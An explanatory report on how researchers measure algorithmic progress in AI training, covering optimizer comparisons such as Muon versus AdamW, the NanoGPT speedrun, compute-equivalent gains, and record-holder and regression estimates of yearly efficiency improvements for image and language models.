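After equal tuning, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The fastest ones treat the parameters of a layer as a matrix instead of adjusting each one separately. They were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 130 million parameters, about 1.3 times at the next two sizes, and only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At the largest size, the benchmarks showed no benefit. With eight times the Chinchilla amount of data, AdamW averaged 67.15% and its best-known rival, Muon, averaged 66.98%.

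Comparing two methods at the same settings can be unfair, because the best settings for one may not suit the other. The Lion optimizer worked best with a weight decay (a steady shrinking of the parameters) of about 0.6, while AdamW needed about 0.1. Wen and colleagues also found that the loss curves of different optimizers can cross several times as the learning rate falls, so a ranking from the middle of a run may reverse by the end.

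These speed-ups are ratios of training data. Wen and colleagues fitted AdamW's loss as a function of the number of tokens for each model size, then calculated how many tokens AdamW would need to match the other optimizer. With the model size fixed, the ratio of tokens equals the ratio of compute under the 6ND formula. But a developer could also enlarge the model to help AdamW catch up, which may take less compute than adding data alone, especially when the model has already seen far more tokens than the compute-optimal number. The gain between two compute-optimal recipes may therefore be smaller than the ratio of tokens. This could be one reason Wen and colleagues found larger speed-ups when they trained the same model on more data.

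### The case of Muon

Muon is the optimizer with the strongest claim to have replaced AdamW. It came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. For each weight matrix, Muon keeps a running average of the gradients, which can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains their strengths. Muon replaces this average with approximately UVᵀ, so that the update is about equally strong in every direction. Calculating U and V exactly would be too slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with five rounds of matrix multiplication.

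The developers claim in their project description, reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, that Muon needs about 1.5 times fewer tokens than Adam and adds less than 2% to the running time. In October 2024, Muon lowered the contest record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a 1.26-fold speed-up. The 31.4-minute record already used a tuned learning rate and rotary encoding, so comparing Muon with the contest's 45-minute starting point would have made the speed-up look 1.8-fold.

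Later estimates vary widely. *Muon* (2025) reports that the Muon optimizer reaches any given loss with 48 to 52% of AdamW's FLOP, a gain of about 2. The experiments scaled Muon's updates to the size of AdamW's so that settings could carry over from one optimizer to the other. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon saves only 10 to 15% of tokens.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute that Muon's advantage over AdamW shrinks as models grow. They derived rules for changing the learning rate and weight decay with model size. With these rules, Muon was about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at every size from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong rules, the advantage quickly disappeared as the models grew. They also consider it a mistake to match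 the size of Muon's updates to that of AdamW's at every scale.

In terms of the formula, Qiu and colleagues suspect that w_new was too high in earlier experiments with large models. This is possible in the study by Wen and colleagues, because at 1.2 billion parameters they checked their extrapolated settings with a full search for AdamW but not for Muon. However, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) again found an advantage of about 10% for ordinary Muon at that size, using a set-up taken from the first study. A variant that fixes the overall size of the weight matrices had an advantage of 20 to 30%.

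| Source | Conditions | Gain over AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| ecosyste.ms | Developers' claim, 124 million parameters | about 1.5 |
| *Muon* | Updates matched to AdamW's size | 1.9 to 2.1 |
| *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* | Large batches | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| Wen and colleagues | 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, separate tuning | up to 1.4, falling to 1.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, scaling rules for the settings | about 1.4 |
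| *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* | 1.2 billion parameters | about 1.1 |

The most carefully tuned studies put Muon's gain between 1.1 and 1.4, but they don't settle whether it shrinks as models grow. Wen and colleagues extrapolated their curves to 7 billion parameters and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW there. In the sequel's one comparable run, at 8 billion parameters, the improved variant of Muon finished with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's. But the experimenters had picked the settings for both runs by hand, and the prediction was about the original Muon rather than the variant.

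Developers of much larger models have adopted Muon anyway. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, names Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. This is good evidence that Muon works at scale, but it doesn't show how much compute it saves. Muon's advantage may also not last through the later stages of training. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, fine-tuned models pretrained with each optimizer and found that the AdamW models performed better once the amount of pretraining data was large enough. Larger models reached that point at fewer tokens per parameter.

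### What a count of operations leaves out

The time a training run takes depends on more than its number of operations:

$$T = \frac{C}{n\,p\,u}$$

C is the training compute, n is the number of chips, p is the peak speed of one chip, and u is the share of that speed the run uses. A compute-equivalent gain measures only savings in C.

FlashAttention is the standard example of an advance that raises u. The attention mechanism compares every token with the tokens before it. A simple program writes the whole table of comparisons to the chip's main memory and reads it back, which can take longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks small enough for the chip's fast internal memory and never stores the whole table. The output is the same and the number of operations hardly changes, so its compute-equivalent gain is about 1, although it saves time, energy and memory.

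Muon can have the opposite problem, saving data but taking longer to train. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports that Muon beat AdamW in every comparison with equal data, on both language and image models. Measured by training time, AdamW was ahead on the language models, because Muon's own calculations took up more than half of the time in the implementation tested. An optimizer that takes half the time doubles the length of each step, which outweighs even a 1.4-fold saving in tokens. Wen and colleagues report that better implementations reduce the overhead to below 10%, but an overhead close to 10% would still cancel a 1.1-fold gain.

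The NanoGPT speedrun measures time directly. Contestants may change almost anything except the stream of training and test data, and they must submit enough runs to show that the average loss is no higher than 3.28, at a significance level of 0.01. This rule matters because random noise can easily look like a small improvement. In a test by METR, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to speed up the record-holding code, but closer checking showed that their gains were noise, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*.

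The early records mix savings in operations with savings in time alone.

| Change | Record before and after, in minutes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned learning rate, rotary encoding | 45 → 31.4 | 1.43 |
| Muon | 31.4 → 24.9 | 1.26 |
| Muon's extra work divided among the chips | 15.2 → 13.1 | 1.16 |
| Newer version of the PyTorch software | 13.1 → 12.0 | 1.09 |
| FlexAttention, with much longer text passages | 7.2 → 5.03 | 1.43 |

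The new version of PyTorch made training 9% faster without changing what the model learned from each token, so its compute-equivalent gain is 1. But over the first 20 records, most of the progress came from using less data. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 3, a factor of 15, while tokens fell from 10 billion to 0.73 billion, a factor of 14. The time per token hardly changed, apparently because some new components slowed each step about as much as better engineering sped it up.

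By March 2026, METR counted 77 records, which had cut the time to 1.43 minutes, 31 times faster than at the start. In June, Wang (2026) reported a run of 77.34 seconds, down from the previous best of 79.7, which brings the total speed-up to about 35. Each record builds on the one before, so the speed-ups multiply exactly. METR attributes about 21 of the factor of 31 to fairly simple changes, such as adjusting settings or adopting a new library. An AI system also found that the compiled program was ignoring one of its settings, a mistake that people had overlooked for months even in this heavily optimised code.

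The gap between the reduction in training time and the reduction in operations is much wider over a longer period. METR cites an estimate by Parker Whitfill that training a model like the original GPT-2 of 2019 has become 707 times faster on the same hardware. He estimates that the operations needed fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or 27 to 41 over seven years. The rest, a factor of roughly 20, would come from running the operations faster, for example with less precise numbers and FlashAttention.

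A recipe that speeds up training for a small model may not help a large one as much. The speedrun's developers concede that some of their tricks probably won't scale. When they applied the October 2024 recipe to a model of 1.5 billion parameters, it matched GPT-2 of that size on one benchmark for \$233 instead of \$576, cutting the cost by a factor of 2.5. On the small model, the same recipe was about 3.5 times faster than the starting point, though the two comparisons use different measures of performance.

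Compute-equivalent gain also doesn't count memory. AdamW stores two running averages for every parameter. Lion stores only one, which saves 400 gigabytes for a model of 100 billion parameters if each number takes four bytes. Wen and colleagues found that Lion and another memory-saving optimizer were at most 5% slower than AdamW, so the compute-equivalent gain of both is about 1 or slightly below. A developer who is short of memory might still choose one of them.

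Finally, some changes matter because they make larger runs possible. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of only 1.67 for AdamW over SGD, using batches of 64 text passages. With batches of more than 128, they found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer with SGD, although they allow that better settings might exist. Large training runs need large batches because developers divide each batch among many chips working in parallel. An optimizer that fails with large batches could therefore make a frontier run impractically slow, even if it needed only 1.67 times as many operations. Methods for splitting one model across many chips also make larger runs possible. They save no operations, so their gain is 1, but without them a model too large for a single chip's memory couldn't be trained efficiently.

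## Tracking the compute needed to match an earlier result

Small experiments measure one change at a time, and the separate gains can't simply be multiplied together. To find out what several years of changes achieved in combination, researchers can look at finished models instead. They choose a level of performance that some past model reached, look for later models that reached it too, and note how much training compute each one used. Only the record-holders count, meaning the models that used less compute than every earlier model at that level. A straight line through the records, with compute on a logarithmic axis, gives the rate of decline:

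$$\log_{10} C_{\min}(t) = a - s\,t$$

C_min(t) is the least compute anyone had used to reach the level by time t, in years, and a and s are fitted constants. The compute requirement falls by a factor of 10^s a year, so it halves every year when s = 0.30.

This method doesn't require extrapolating a scaling curve, but it can't separate the effects of architecture, data and tuning, and random errors show up as progress. The record for the lowest compute used to match the earlier result can only fall as more models appear. Even if methods never improved, a model whose compute was underestimated would eventually set a new record.

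### Image recognition from 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown got their figure of 44 by comparing later networks with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. AlexNet names the object in a photograph from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures. Their copy had a top-5 accuracy of 79.1%, meaning the correct label was among its five best guesses for that share of the test pictures. They took open-source versions of the later networks, trained most of them with the suggested settings, and recorded how many epochs (passes through the 1.28 million training pictures) each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy.

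Training compute is the number of epochs times the number of images times the operations per image, multiplied by three to include the backward pass. AlexNet needed 90 epochs at 0.77 billion operations per image, or about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. EfficientNet-b0 (2019) needed 4 epochs at 0.39 billion operations per image to match it, or about 6.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which is 44 times less. The table combines the paper's breakdown with the dates in OpenAI's list of records.

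| Record-holder | Date | Reduction in epochs | Reduction in FLOP per epoch | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet did more than twice as much arithmetic per picture as AlexNet but needed far fewer training passes. ShuffleNet's reduction in compute came more from doing less arithmetic per pass. Over the seven years, the compute requirement halved about every 16 months, or fell by a factor of 1.7 a year. Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period.

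A more accurate network doesn't necessarily need less compute to match an earlier result. VGG-11 ended up more accurate than AlexNet but needed 1.4 times more compute to match AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1%. ResNet-50 reaches 92.9%, but it needed only 2.2 times less compute than AlexNet to reach 79.1%, and GoogLeNet had already done better. ResNet-50 was too large for such a modest target. When Hernandez and Brown scaled it down, it matched AlexNet with 2.1 times less compute than the full-size version.

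They also reported that the measured gain was sensitive to when AlexNet's training stopped. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30 instead of 44. The last third of the run added only 0.3 percentage points, but all of its compute counts toward AlexNet's total, while each later network's compute is counted only until it matches AlexNet's accuracy.

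The learning-rate schedule mattered even more. Many of the later networks originally matched AlexNet at epoch 31, just after a scheduled tenfold cut in the learning rate. Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden cuts with a smooth decline for every network except AlexNet. This made no meaningful difference to final accuracy but often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4, which is equivalent to 16 to 32 months of progress at the rate they found.

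Other biases make the estimate of 44 too low. Developers had designed the later networks for high final accuracy, and Hernandez and Brown did little to tune them to reach 79.1% quickly. Hernandez and Brown also believed that their copy of AlexNet started from better initial parameter values than the original.

Progress on other tasks was faster. In translation from English to French, the Transformer matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute three years later, which means the compute needed halved every six months. The older system had used 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The Transformer's full run took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and it matched the older system about 20% of the way through. For the game Dota 2, OpenAI retrained its system two months after it had beaten the world champions and needed five times less compute. But the first system had spent some of its compute adapting to changes in the game,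 which the publisher made about every two weeks during the system's ten months of training.

All these records begin with the first system to reach the level, so they leave out the progress that made the level reachable. Hernandez and Brown give the example of DQN, an early game-playing system. Scaling it up to play Go as well as AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used, or more. Nobody ran that experiment, so a record that starts with AlphaGo omits this gain. They think the factor of 44 may strongly underestimate progress in image recognition for the same reason.

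### Easy and hard targets

When scaling curves aren't parallel, the choice of performance target can determine how much of the improvement is credited to better algorithms. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, point out that early methods can reach an easy target with a moderate increase in compute, which makes better algorithms look unimportant. For a hard target, early methods might need an almost unlimited amount of compute, so better algorithms seem to explain nearly all of the improvement.

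They estimated the halving time for five levels of top-1 accuracy, which counts only the network's first guess. The yearly factors in the last column follow from the halving times.

| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time in months | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000× |

The first four rows differ by less than a factor of two, but the last is not a plausible estimate of a year's progress. Only the newest models reach 88%, so the trend at that level covers a short period. Scaling it to a full year magnifies any difference between the few models it includes.

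Hernandez and Brown had also worried about this, and repeated their analysis at ResNet-50's accuracy of 92.9%. They found a tenfold gain and a halving time of 17 months, close to the 16 months for AlexNet. OpenAI's list of records also gives a factor of 10, but its compute figures for the same two networks give a ratio of about 23. With the dates in the list, that ratio would mean a halving time of about 12 months, so the agreement between the two targets is weaker evidence than it first appears.

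### Language models from 2023 to 2025

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher (2025) applied the method to recent language models. Scher took training compute estimates from Epoch AI's database, with a few corrections, and measured performance by the testing company Artificial Analysis's index, an average of ten benchmarks. The main analysis used about 80 models with reasonably reliable compute estimates. For each of a series of index scores, Scher fitted a line through the models that had set a new record for the least compute used to reach that score.

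| Index score | Record-holders | Period | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8.6× |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | January to September 2025 | 26× |
| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 16× |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2.1× |

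The median over all the scores is a 16-fold reduction a year, so the compute requirement halves about every three months. Scher also calculated a weighted average of the logarithms, with subjective weights that favour scores with many models. It comes to a 57-fold reduction a year, which the title rounds to "60×". This average depends heavily on the score of 45, without which the same weights give about 25-fold.

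The record at 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute. Scher acknowledges that nobody improved algorithms tenfold in that week. But without Grok 3, the compute needed still falls by a factor of more than 3,000 a year, so one bad starting point doesn't explain the whole anomaly.

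In an even stranger case from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around five times less compute. Repeating that fivefold fall every month for a year would reduce compute by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million. Scher's main analysis doesn't include this comparison because it excludes models with unreliable compute estimates, including Grok 4.

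Estimates for the lowest scores suffer from a shortage of early models. GPT-4, which scored 21.5, is the first model counted as reaching 5, 10, 15 and 20 points. Months earlier, GPT-3.5 Turbo had scored 8.3, but it is excluded because it has no compute estimate. The record for a score of 5 therefore begins with a model far better than the target requires, which probably exaggerates the later decline in compute needed. Hernandez and Brown avoided this problem by setting the target at AlexNet's own accuracy.

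Errors in the compute estimates matter too, since the method always picks the lowest figure. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a rate of about 200× per year because the database had the wrong compute for a couple of models. Missing data can also distort the starting points. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level first and may have needed less compute, but there is no good public estimate of its compute.

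As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, scored higher after training with about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, one-eleventh as much. This is close to the rate of 57-fold a year, which predicts an elevenfold fall in 7.1 months. However, the newer model reasons at length before it answers, and it produced about 60 million tokens on the index's tests, against 8.5 million for the older one. Generating the extra tokens takes compute each time someone uses the model, which offsets some of the saving in training.

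One commenter on the post argued that the results depended heavily on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which are both widely thought to have used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher repeated the analysis without them. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, so the commenter withdrew the claim. The commenter also objected that the results range too widely for anyone to trust a particular figure, and that objection still stands. Even with only the most reliable compute estimates, the rates at different scores range from 1.2 to more than 19,000 times a year.

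Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the same approach to their own capability scale. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10. They put the analysis in an appendix because they trusted it less than their statistical estimate. Scher replied that this simpler method at least used more models.

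Scher's final estimate, which also takes earlier research into account, is 20 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 2 and 200. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2025. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 someone would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth as much. The commenter disagreed with Scher's method but made a similar prediction, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Artificial Analysis changes the benchmarks in its index over time, so a fair test of these predictions needs scores on the 2025 version.

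### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Scher's estimate describes how quickly others can match a level of performance with less compute once someone has reached it. This matters for predicting when a university, a small company or a criminal group could afford to train a model as capable as today's best. Forecasters of the most advanced systems instead need to know how fast the best models would improve through better methods if compute stayed the same. Nobody can observe that rate directly, because it depends on how well the old methods would have worked with much more compute than anyone used with them.

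Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier because followers already know that the result is possible and may know how the leader achieved it. They can also train a small model on a larger model's output, which is called distillation. A laboratory that used 10²⁵ FLOP to train its best model might distil it into a nearly equal model with 10²⁴. That is a tenfold gain in catching up, but as Epoch AI notes, distillation doesn't let the laboratory get a *better* model out of 10²⁵ FLOP. On the other hand, if extra compute brings rapidly diminishing returns at the frontier, matching a better algorithm there by scaling alone could take vastly more compute, which would make the algorithm's compute-equivalent gain correspondingly large.

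Hernandez and Brown estimated that the effective compute of the largest training runs grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied the growth in training compute, a factor of about 300,000, by 25, the efficiency gain at AlexNet's level by 2018. But the 25 comes from a network that matched AlexNet with about 10¹⁶ FLOP, and they applied it to the largest runs in the world. They called this part of their work more speculative and thought that 25 was probably too low for such runs.

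Epoch AI comes closer to the frontier question by holding compute fixed instead of performance. It compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in August 2025, and reports that both took the same amount of compute to train. The hardware figures are consistent with this. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, the larger 120b version took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips and the 20b version almost ten times fewer. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format usually used for training. At 40% of that speed, 210,000 hours gives about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly the same as GPT-3's 3.15 × 10²³.

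With equal compute, gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU. Epoch AI used the scores of OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models to estimate how MMLU performance rises with pretraining compute, then converted the improvement into a compute-equivalent gain of about 2 to 5 times a year. Over the five years between the two models, that compounds to a factor of between 30 and 3,000.

Even the top of that range is well below Scher's median of 16 times a year, although the two estimates cover different periods and use different tests. Some of the gain has causes other than new training algorithms. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, when about 20 would have used its compute better. The newer model, unlike GPT-3, can reason before it answers. OpenAI also had much stronger models by 2025 and could have used their output to train the newer model, so even this comparison may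 include some catching up with existing models.

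## Estimating yearly progress from published models

Few models ever set a record for low compute, so a method that looks only at record-holders ignores most of the evidence. Researchers can use the other models too if they assume a formula that links performance to training compute and publication date. They fit the formula's constants to as many models as they can, and calculate the yearly gain from those constants. In its simplest form, the formula is

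$$P = k\ln C + b$$

P is performance on some suitable scale, C is training compute, and k determines how much performance rises with compute. The last term, b, stands for everything else that raises performance, and researchers usually assume that it grows by the same amount, Δb, every year. If performance is to stay the same while b grows by Δb, then k ln C has to fall by Δb. The compute needed for a given performance therefore falls each year by a factor of

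$$\exp\left(\frac{\Delta b}{k}\right)$$

If doubling training compute adds 2 points to a test score, and scores at a fixed level of compute rise by 3 points a year, then a year of better methods raises scores as much as one and a half doublings of compute, or a factor of 2.8.

Nobody can observe b directly. It is the part of performance left over after the fit accounts for compute, so it also includes the effects of better data and any errors in the compute estimates that change over time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with how economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that more labour and capital can't explain.

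### Image classifiers

Erdil and Besiroglu applied this approach to 124 image classifiers tested on ImageNet. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so instead of a straight line they used the product of two S-shaped curves, one for effective compute and one for effective data. A shortage of either therefore limits accuracy. In their fit, the compute term rises by 0.154 for each unit of ln C and by 0.159 for each year.

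These two numbers correspond to k and Δb. Their ratio is 1.03, so the compute needed falls by a factor of e^1.03, or 2.8, a year. When Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to many random resamples of their data, effective compute doubled every 8.95 months on average, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months. Effective compute therefore grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, with an interval of 1.4 to 10. They found no clear sign that methods had become better at using data, since the yearly term for data was small and its interval included zero.

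Erdil and Besiroglu found a much shorter doubling time than the 16 months in Hernandez and Brown's study. One reason they give is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. They also suggest that their estimate captures faster software libraries. But faster libraries don't reduce the number of operations, so they can only affect the estimate for models whose compute Erdil and Besiroglu inferred from hours of chip time and an assumed share of the chip's peak speed. For those models, the extra progress would be a measurement error.

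Erdil and Besiroglu also asked how much of the improvement in accuracy came from better methods and how much from more compute and data. The answer depends on which change is made first. Suppose an old model has 60% accuracy and a new one has 80%. The old method would reach 66% with the new compute, and the new method would reach 70% with the old compute. If compute changes first, it contributes 6 points and the method contributes 14. If the method changes first, each contributes 10.

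They solved this with Shapley values, which come from game theory and average a factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. In the example, compute gets 8 points and the method 12, so the method accounts for 60% of the improvement. With three factors (methods, compute and data), there are six orders. The table gives some of their results.

| Models compared | Fall in error, in percentage points | Better methods | More compute | More data |
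|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet and ResNet-50 | 23.7 | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet and ViT-e | 27.6 | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L | 6.6 | 25% | 50% | 25% |

*Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022), a short summary of the study, attributes roughly 45% of overall progress to compute, 45% to methods and 10% to data. These shares don't measure how fast methods improve. If developers start increasing compute faster, the share for methods can fall even while methods improve at a constant rate.

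### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho and colleagues used the same approach in their 2024 study of language models. They gathered results for more than 400 models on three standard test texts, two made of Wikipedia articles and one called the Penn Treebank. They kept the 231 models for which they had the loss, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data, then removed about 50 of these by limiting each paper to three models.

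Their formula is the Chinchilla scaling law without a floor, in which the effective parameters and effective data grow over time:

$$L = \frac{A}{\left(N e^{gt}\right)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left(D e^{ht}\right)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the yearly growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. Because compute is proportional to N times D, effective compute grows at the rate g + h.

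The fit gives αg = 0.004 with α = 0.068, and βh = 0.036 with β = 0.040. Dividing by α and β gives a g of about 0.06 and an h of 0.90. These sum to 0.96, so effective compute doubles about every 8.7 months. Over many resamples of the data, the median doubling time was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At the median rate, effective compute grows about 2.7 times a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. People often round this to "3 times a year".

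Taken literally, these constants mean that almost all the progress came from getting more out of each token of training data, but neither of the two yearly terms differs reliably from zero on its own. When one comes out higher in a resample, the other comes out lower, so the data determine the total much better than either term. The formula also doesn't separate improvements in the training text from improvements in how much models learn from the same text.

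Ho and colleagues chose this formula from about 90 variants. They tested each variant by leaving out each model in turn, fitting the formula to the rest, and predicting the missing result. Combining the ten best variants gave a doubling time of 7.8 months, but widened the interval to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, equivalent to a yearly gain of 1.6 to 256 times. Uncertainty about the formula therefore adds a great deal to the uncertainty from the limited data.

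Changes in how researchers test models could also look like algorithmic progress. Researchers usually test newer models on longer passages of text, which makes the next token easier to predict. By a rough calculation, the yearly reduction in loss from longer passages was 10 to 60% of the reduction from all measured algorithmic progress. Adjusting for different vocabulary sizes made little difference, changing the doubling time only to 8.0 months.

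The study's best-known figure is that better methods improved performance between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. This total is extrapolated from the yearly rate, and no pair of models in the data shows a gain as large as 10,000. The total is also very sensitive to the doubling time. Over nine years, a doubling time of 7.8 months gives a factor of about 15,000, and one of 8.4 months gives about 7,400. The ends of the preferred formula's interval, 4.5 and 14.3 months, give about 17 million and 190. Gundlach and colleagues later ran experiments to try to account for the 22,000-fold gain.

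Over the same period, training compute grew about a million-fold, so on a logarithmic scale it accounts for nearly 60% of the growth in effective compute. In a Shapley analysis, compute and data played an even larger role. Better methods explain 41% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM, but less than 5% from a 2018 Transformer to GPT-2 a year later. For most pairs of models, their share was between 5 and 40%.

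Ho and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the gain from the Transformer itself. They assumed that Transformers have a loss lower by a constant percentage than other designs with the same parameters, data and date. The best fit was a 4.6% reduction, equivalent to using 7.2 times the compute, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. The fitted scaling curve is very flat, so even a small reduction in loss requires much more compute.

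### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Loss on Wikipedia articles is a poor measure of today's chatbots, and newer models soon get nearly full marks on most benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. It assumes that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases relative to difficulty, reaching 50% when the two are equal. Ho and colleagues fitted these values to 1,324 scores from 179 models. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models have improved by about 0.55 a year.

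To estimate algorithmic progress, they returned to the simplest formula, with capability as P. They first measured k within families of models that share a training recipe but differ in size, so any difference in capability within a family should come from compute. They then used this k to calculate b for every model, and measured how fast b had risen among the most capable ones. They left out distilled models, whose own training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model they learned from.

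For the first generation of Meta's LLaMA language models, k is 0.18, which means that doubling compute adds about 0.12 to capability. With this k, b rose by 0.30 a year, which is a yearly gain of exp(0.30/0.18), or about 5. Using the other two families results in different gains.

| Family used to measure k | k | Δb per year | Yearly gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 | 2 to 10 |
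| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 | 7 to 50 |

(With the rounded constants shown, the last gain would be 28 instead of 20. Rounding alone can cause a difference this large.)

A smaller k raises the estimate in two ways. If extra compute does less for capability, better methods must have done more, so Δb is larger. The same Δb is also worth more compute when compute does less. Let G be the yearly growth factor of the compute used for the best models, whose capability rises by 0.55 a year. Then Δb is 0.55 − k ln G, and the yearly gain is

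$$\frac{\exp(0.55/k)}{G}$$

With G at about 4, this reproduces all three rows, giving gains of 5.3 for a k of 0.18, 3.9 for 0.20 and 24 for 0.12. Lowering k by a third, from 0.18 to 0.12, more than quadruples the gain. Each k comes from just four models, and Ho and colleagues couldn't explain why the k for LLaMA 3.1 was so low. They were suspicious of it but had no strong reason to leave it out.

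Averaging the three values gives a k of 0.168 and a central estimate of about 6× per year, with a range of 1× to 50× across the families. Following the models with the highest b, instead of the most capable ones, raises the central estimate to 9×. Including distilled models lowers the central estimate to about 5×.

As an alternative, Ho and colleagues measured k across every model with a compute estimate, regardless of family or date, and got 0.22. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so this slope includes some of the effect of better methods. The yearly gain fell to 2.7. When they instead fitted compute and date together across all the models, the gain rose to 20, with an interval of 7 to 40, which corresponds to a k of about 0.12. The data therefore support a yearly gain of about 3 or 20, depending on how one separates the effects of compute and better methods,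 which increased together.

They also compared models directly, without a formula. Among models with similar training compute, capability rose by 0.1 to 1.6 a year, depending on the amount of compute, with a median of about 0.4. With the average k, a rise of 0.4 corresponds to a factor of 11, close to the median of 10 they found by following record-holders. They had little confidence in either check. Comparing Grok 4 with GPT-5 gives the absurd rate of 5¹² a year, which they include in a footnote to warn how misleading such comparisons can be.

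### When better methods and bigger runs go together

The 2024 study assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that under this assumption, one company could not have better algorithms than another company or a university in the same year. Such differences would not bias the estimate if they were unrelated to the size of training runs. But developers choose how much compute and data to use after learning from small experiments how good their methods are.

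If developers with better methods also tend to use more data, their models are better for both reasons. But the formula contains only the amount of data and the date, so the fit attributes the whole advantage to data. The estimated β is then too high and the yearly term too low, and their ratio understates progress. If developers with better methods instead use less data, perhaps because they can already beat their competitors without more, the fit underestimates what data contributes and overstates progress.

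Whitfill measured the effect in a simulation. He took the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study, set the true rate of progress at 45% a year, and generated artificial losses for models whose developers had methods of varying quality. Progress appeared to be 16.5% a year when the correlation between the quality of methods and the amount of data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of the error depends on how much methods differ between developers, so Whitfill advises against taking the exact numbers too seriously.

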